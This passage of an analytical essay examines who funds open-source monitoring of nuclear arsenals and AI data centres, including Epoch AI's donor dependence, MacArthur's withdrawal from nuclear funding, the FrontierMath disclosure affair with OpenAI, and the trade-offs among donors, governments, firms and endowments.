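These totals exclude contracts, smaller gifts and a grant from Schmidt Sciences whose size Epoch doesn't state. Most of the increase in 2026 comes from a $22.7 million grant that Coefficient Giving made in October, which is nearly half of all it has given Epoch. Epoch doesn't say how many years the grant covers, so its yearly budget may have grown much less than the totals in the table.

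About $44.4 million of Coefficient Giving's money is general support, which Epoch can spend as it sees fit. The rest is $2.74 million for the data-centre tracker, $600,000 for computing and $70,000 for improving a mathematics test. Only the tracker grant has monitoring as its stated purpose, but the general support presumably also pays for the database of AI models and the estimates of smuggled chips.

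### MacArthur leaves the nuclear field

The MacArthur Foundation gave about $100 million from 2015 to 2020 to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons, on top of $460 million over the previous three decades, according to its *Nuclear Challenges*. That averages about $17 million a year over the six years. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* puts the foundation's recent giving at around $20 million a year, and Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, gives an average of $15 million a year for 2014 to 2020, so the three estimates roughly agree.

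Alexandra Toma ran an association of peace and security funders but wrote the paper in a personal capacity. She used the association's data to estimate that private donors gave about $47 million a year to nuclear issues. This figure is an average, so it doesn't show changes from year to year, and it covers everything from training diplomats to campaigning against nuclear weapons. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch more than half that amount in 2026 alone.

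The MacArthur Foundation had treated its nuclear programme as a "Big Bet", a time-limited effort to achieve a large change. It hired a consultancy, ORS Impact, to evaluate the programme in 2020. The consultants found that grantees had produced credible policy ideas and kept diplomatic channels open. But they saw no "line-of-sight" to MacArthur's goals, which were a stronger system of nuclear controls by 2025 and an agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030. MacArthur made a last round of grants, worth about $30 million. According to an earlier version of its *Nuclear Challenges* page, the foundation made the final grants in 2022 and expected all the projects to finish in 2024.

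Monitoring groups could hardly have passed that test. An analyst who counts China's silos correctly has done the job even if no treaty follows. But MacArthur had set out to end the production of bomb material, not to improve public information, and a foundation is entitled to stop paying for work that doesn't serve its aims.

Michael Krepon, who co-founded the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank that received MacArthur money, thought the foundation had set the wrong aim. His *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* argues that large problems need steady management and that homelessness, which he said would be MacArthur's next big bet, would persist too. This is a good objection to judging the programme by whether it solved the problem. His claim that each year without a nuclear catastrophe was a success for donors is much less convincing, because most years would probably have passed without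 one even without MacArthur's grants.

### The predicted gap

Toma predicted a shortfall of about $5 million a year after 2023, the difference between MacArthur's $15 million and the $10 million a year that another funder, Longview Philanthropy, expected to give. She also warned that the totals were misleading, because MacArthur had supported several organisations with few other large donors, and Longview might prefer different ones.

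New donors can also disappear quickly. Toma praised Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, for understanding how much political power matters to anyone seeking change. His company went bankrupt five months after her paper came out.

The best evidence on what replaced the MacArthur Foundation's money is its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024). Ten organisations that MacArthur considered essential to the field had shared $12.8 million in flexible final grants. By mid-2024 nearly half had found "some form or amount" of replacement funding. Most of the ten still worried that they couldn't carry on as before, a couple thought their organisation or the field was in crisis, and a couple were confident.

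The evaluation gives no total for the new money, so it can't show whether Toma's $5 million figure was right. Its evidence also comes largely from people with something at stake. Grantees, who gave 32 of the 62 interviews, had reason to stress the damage, and MacArthur had reason to hope it had left responsibly.

Some of the damage wouldn't show up in a total. A few grantees said that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of scarce funding and poor working conditions. Nuclear analysts take years to train, so a group that loses its junior staff because it lost one grant can't replace them as soon as the next grant arrives.

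### How much pays for monitoring

Funders of nuclear work seldom specify how much of a grant is for monitoring weapons programmes. The MacArthur Foundation's *Middlebury Institute of International Studies at Monterey* lists 18 grants to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) since 2010, worth $10.8 million. Only one, for $430,000 in 2016, mentions open-source tools, and it also covered two other projects. Two flexible grants, worth $4.5 million together, could have paid for almost any nuclear work at the centre. Monitoring could therefore have received anywhere from less than 4% of the money to about 46%, or a little over half if research on smuggling networks counts as monitoring.

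The larger flexible grant, $2.6 million over three and a half years from 2018, covered the period when Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth found the Yumen silos. There is no evidence that it paid for their work, but flexible funding suits this kind of discovery. Nobody outside government knew the silo field existed, so researchers could not have applied for a grant to study it.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has smaller grants that are easier to connect with monitoring. Its Nuclear Information Project produces the Nuclear Notebook's warhead estimates. Ploughshares, a fund that supports work against nuclear weapons, records $85,000 for the project in its *2020 Annual Report*. Love's *Federation of American Scientists* lists $35,000 from the Prospect Hill Foundation. That $35,000 would buy about a hundred sharp satellite images at a few hundred dollars each, leaving no money for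 analysis.

In November 2025 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) announced a larger grant, $500,000 over two years from the Carnegie Corporation of New York. According to *FAS Receives $500k Grant On Emerging Disruptive Technologies* (2025), FAS and a British partner will study how well new technology can track mobile missile launchers and submarines. The grant funds research about monitoring more than monitoring itself. A state that fears losing its hidden missiles may be tempted to fire them early, so the research could find reasons to publish less. The Carnegie Corporation's *Federation of American Scientists* describes a project that will advise open-source analysts on how to avoid adding to nuclear instability.

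FAS's total income is a poor guide to how much funding its warhead counting receives, because the total includes money for other work. In 2024 the Walton Family Foundation gave FAS $13 million for a programme called the Community Funding Accelerator, according to Grantable's *Federation of American Scientists*. That gift was 26 times the size of the Carnegie grant.

David Albright's Institute for Science and International Security works almost entirely on nuclear weapons, so its accounts are more informative. It took in $538,300 in the year to June 2022 and spent $588,900, according to Intellispect's *Institute For Science & International Security*. Cause IQ puts its income for the following year at $1.27 million, nearly all of it from grants and donations. Its income therefore more than doubled in a year, and it could presumably fall by half as quickly.

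Epoch's grant for tracking data centres is more than twice the Institute's total income in its better year. The difference may partly reflect Epoch's costs, since it buys high-resolution images of many sites, but it also shows that much more money is now available for monitoring AI than for monitoring weapons programmes.

### The Martin Center loses its graduate school

CNS belongs to Middlebury, a Vermont college that has run a graduate institute in Monterey, California. Middlebury says its trustees voted in August 2025 to end the institute's in-person programmes, and that the college decided in April 2026 to close the remaining online degrees in August 2027. It will keep CNS, with offices in Monterey, Washington, Vermont and Vienna.

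In August 2026 Soka University of America agreed to buy the Monterey campus, and Middlebury expected the sale to close in September. Soka plans to continue eight in-person and three online programmes there. The Monterey County Weekly reported that CNS would stay on the campus. The centre has therefore survived, but it is losing the graduate school that supplied it with research assistants and people to train. After 2027 it may recruit from Soka's new institute, though those students will belong to a different university.

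The change comes at an awkward time for the finances of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, which says that foundations and private citizens support its work. MacArthur no longer funds it, and the Carnegie Corporation of New York's most recent listed grant for its core work was for two years from September 2024. Carnegie had renewed that support every two years since 2014, so another renewal would be no surprise. But Carnegie's *Middlebury College* mostly describes the grants' purpose as training diplomats and young specialists. If money becomes scarce, the centre may find satellite analysis harder to fund than teaching.

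Governments pay for some of the centre's work other than monitoring weapons programmes. Japan has given money for an endowment at the centre's Vienna office, according to Middlebury, and the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* lists C$249,062 for a workshop on AI and connected devices in nuclear plants.

### What the payers might want

A donor that provides 96% of an organisation's gifts can influence its work without giving orders, because staff know what the donor cares about and when the grant runs out. Coefficient Giving also funds a lot of research on the dangers of advanced AI, so a reader who thinks those dangers are exaggerated may suspect that Epoch prefers findings that make AI look fast and powerful.

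Published methods address that suspicion fairly well, since anyone who distrusts the estimate for Colossus 2 can count the cooling units again. They address doubts about what Epoch chooses to study less well. Epoch could have spent the tracker's $2.74 million on, say, the effects of AI on wages, and no outsider can tell whether its donor's interests influenced the choice.

Government money can affect the choice of subject too. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Institute Funders* lists the US Department of Energy, Japan's foreign ministry and the IAEA among its past and present funders, and says no foreign government currently funds the Institute. The list gives no dates or amounts, so readers can't tell whether the Energy Department was funding the Institute in 2002, when it publicised doubts among the department's centrifuge specialists about Iraq's aluminium tubes.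 Nor can they tell whether the IAEA still funds the Institute, which regularly reviews the agency's reports.

The Institute criticised the IAEA's June 2026 report for leaving out damage visible in commercial images. That counts in its favour, but the dates and sums of the donations it receives would be more useful to readers than this one example.

Satellite companies also support this work by donating images. Planet gave FAS sharper images of the Hami silo field, and such gifts don't appear in any total of grants. The company gets publicity from a famous discovery, and the analysts get images they might not be able to afford. The gifts give analysts a reason to avoid offending the company, for example by criticising its decision to withhold other images, though I doubt the company gains much influence over how many silos they count.

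### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch came closest to a conflict of interest when OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch developed to test AI models. Epoch didn't disclose the funding until December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known who was paying. Critics asked whether OpenAI had seen the problems before testing its model on them.

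Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, replied in January 2025 that Epoch had made a mistake. He wrote that the contract had stopped Epoch from revealing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians. He confirmed that OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch withheld a separate set, and OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems it could see.

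Outsiders can't check whether anyone has kept a verbal promise. The hidden problems are a much better safeguard, because Epoch can see whether a model does suspiciously worse on them. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of o3 and reported a score of about 10%. OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power, so this result doesn't prove that the earlier score was false. Still, Epoch published a figure that embarrassed the company that had paid for the test.

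Epoch AI has since contradicted another customer, xAI, which it lists as a client for model evaluations in 2025. In January 2026 it published the image suggesting that xAI's data centre had only about a third of the cooling that Elon Musk's claim implied. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also been clients.

Epoch now promises to disclose any research sponsorship by AI companies and any agreement that gives them access to data. Such disclosure would have prevented the worst of the FrontierMath affair. Epoch still doesn't publish the value of the contracts, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI provides 1% of Epoch's income or 20%. Publishing those sums would settle the question with little downside for Epoch, unless customers objected.

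Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, within a broader portfolio. It argues that this would give it more money if AI comes to matter more. But its work can affect companies whose shares it may own. For instance, an estimate that smugglers are carrying hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips into China could lead to tighter export controls and lower sales. In a diversified portfolio, the incentive to skew its findings is probably tiny, but Epoch could easily remove the doubt by saying how much it holds.

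### Why the work might stay with donors

A donor can pay for monitoring and give the results away. A company can't do that for long without other income, and a government has the reasons for secrecy seen throughout these cases. A diplomat from a country with no spy satellites can read the Nuclear Notebook as easily as a Pentagon official can. Only a funder who values the benefit to strangers will pay for such open access.

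Donors can also tolerate unwelcome findings. FAS and some of its funders support arms control, yet it reported finding a silo field, which helped the case for more American missiles. A government official might have withheld a publicly funded finding that undercut his own policy. Still, one example can't show how often donors' preferences keep a project from starting.

Neutrality is the weakest of the usual arguments for donor funding. Epoch doesn't lobby or recommend policies, and it says its staff disagree about whether AI progress will be good for the world. But MacArthur's last grants included money for research meant to challenge and ultimately replace the theory of nuclear deterrence. Although private money frees a group from a government's interests, it doesn't free it from the interests of the foundation that funds it. The advantage comes from having several donors with different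 aims, which Epoch doesn't have.

State funding isn't obviously safer than donor funding. The CIA ended its public translation service, and the US government cut off funding for the Yale researchers who were documenting war crimes. It has also reportedly limited funding for two international non-proliferation agencies (Stricker, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, October 2026).

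### Why it might not

Donors also leave. Toma points out that MacArthur was not the first nuclear funder to go, and Krepon called its departure "the latest in a sad progression". A foundation can change its priorities after one review, and no voter or customer can make it stay. Epoch's other listed donors have recently given at a rate of at most about $1.4 million a year. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding Epoch, they could not replace even Coefficient's 2022 grant at that rate.

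Donors also can't guarantee the material that analysts need. Planet's 2026 restrictions applied whether or not a group could pay for images. AI companies decide what to reveal about their training runs, and a grant of $22.7 million doesn't give analysts access to a number that OpenAI won't release. More money helps with work that depends on labour, such as searching permits, counting fans and checking old pictures.

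The public may also need donors less than it used to, because other people now do similar work.

Newsrooms can investigate a single event, especially during a war. The *Washington Post* counted damage at 15 American bases in 2026, when it had the reporters and a reason to work quickly. But an editor who will pay for images of a burning air base is unlikely to pay someone to recount Chinese missile garages every year, even when little has happened. News organisations could sustain damage assessments and occasional exposés, but probably not a long series of arsenal estimates.

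**Universities** are good at developing new methods. Stanford students helped date the start of the tunnels at Natanz, and academic researchers worked out how to measure a power plant's pollution from orbit. Universities can also train the next analysts. But academics advance their careers more by developing new techniques than by repeatedly updating old tables, and students leave when they graduate. A university can also abandon a programme as easily as a foundation can, as Middlebury's retreat from Monterey shows.

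Paid research firms are the strongest rivals to donor-funded groups, particularly in monitoring AI. SemiAnalysis counted chillers at Colossus 2 about two weeks before the date of Epoch's count. Investors want to know how fast data centres are growing, and Epoch's customers include the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates and an investment fund, Sequoia Capital Global Equities. Banks also have reason to pay firms such as Kharon to investigate sanctions evasion. If all donors withdrew, firms would still count cooling equipment and trace front companies, but most of the results would go to subscribers, and everyone else would see only what the firms chose to release for free.

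Pakistan's warhead count has fewer obvious customers. A few defence companies might buy it, though they would benefit from a high number. Commercial demand could therefore sustain much of the work on data centres and trade, but little of the work on counting nuclear weapons.

### Mixed income and endowments

A group can combine these sources of money. C4ADS, which exposed Dandong Hongxiang's trade with North Korea in 2016, had an income of $2.3 million that year and $15.2 million in 2024. ProPublica's *The Center For Advanced Defense Studies Inc* shows that 31% of the 2024 total came from services, up from 10%. An outsider can't tell from the tax data who bought those services or whether the customers want the results published. Contributions, the other main category, can include government grants as well as private gifts.

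The Stimson Center, which runs the North Korea monitoring site 38 North, has a broader mix of funders. InfluenceWatch's *Henry L. Stimson Center*, citing the centre's own figures, attributes about 45% of its 2023 revenue to foundations, 18% to foreign governments, 17% to the US government and 12% to companies. Losing any one funder would hurt the centre less than losing Coefficient Giving would hurt Epoch. But governments provided more than a third of its revenue, which is awkward if it wants to publish something they dislike.

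An endowment would deal more directly with the risk that donors leave. At a 4% annual return, it would take about $14.7 million to cover the $588,900 that Albright's institute spent in the year to June 2022. That is roughly what MacArthur used to give the whole nuclear field each year. Foundations may dislike endowing a group because it would keep the money even if its work got worse or its subject stopped mattering, and they could no longer threaten to leave. Losing that threat may be acceptable for work whose value depends on doing the same count every year.
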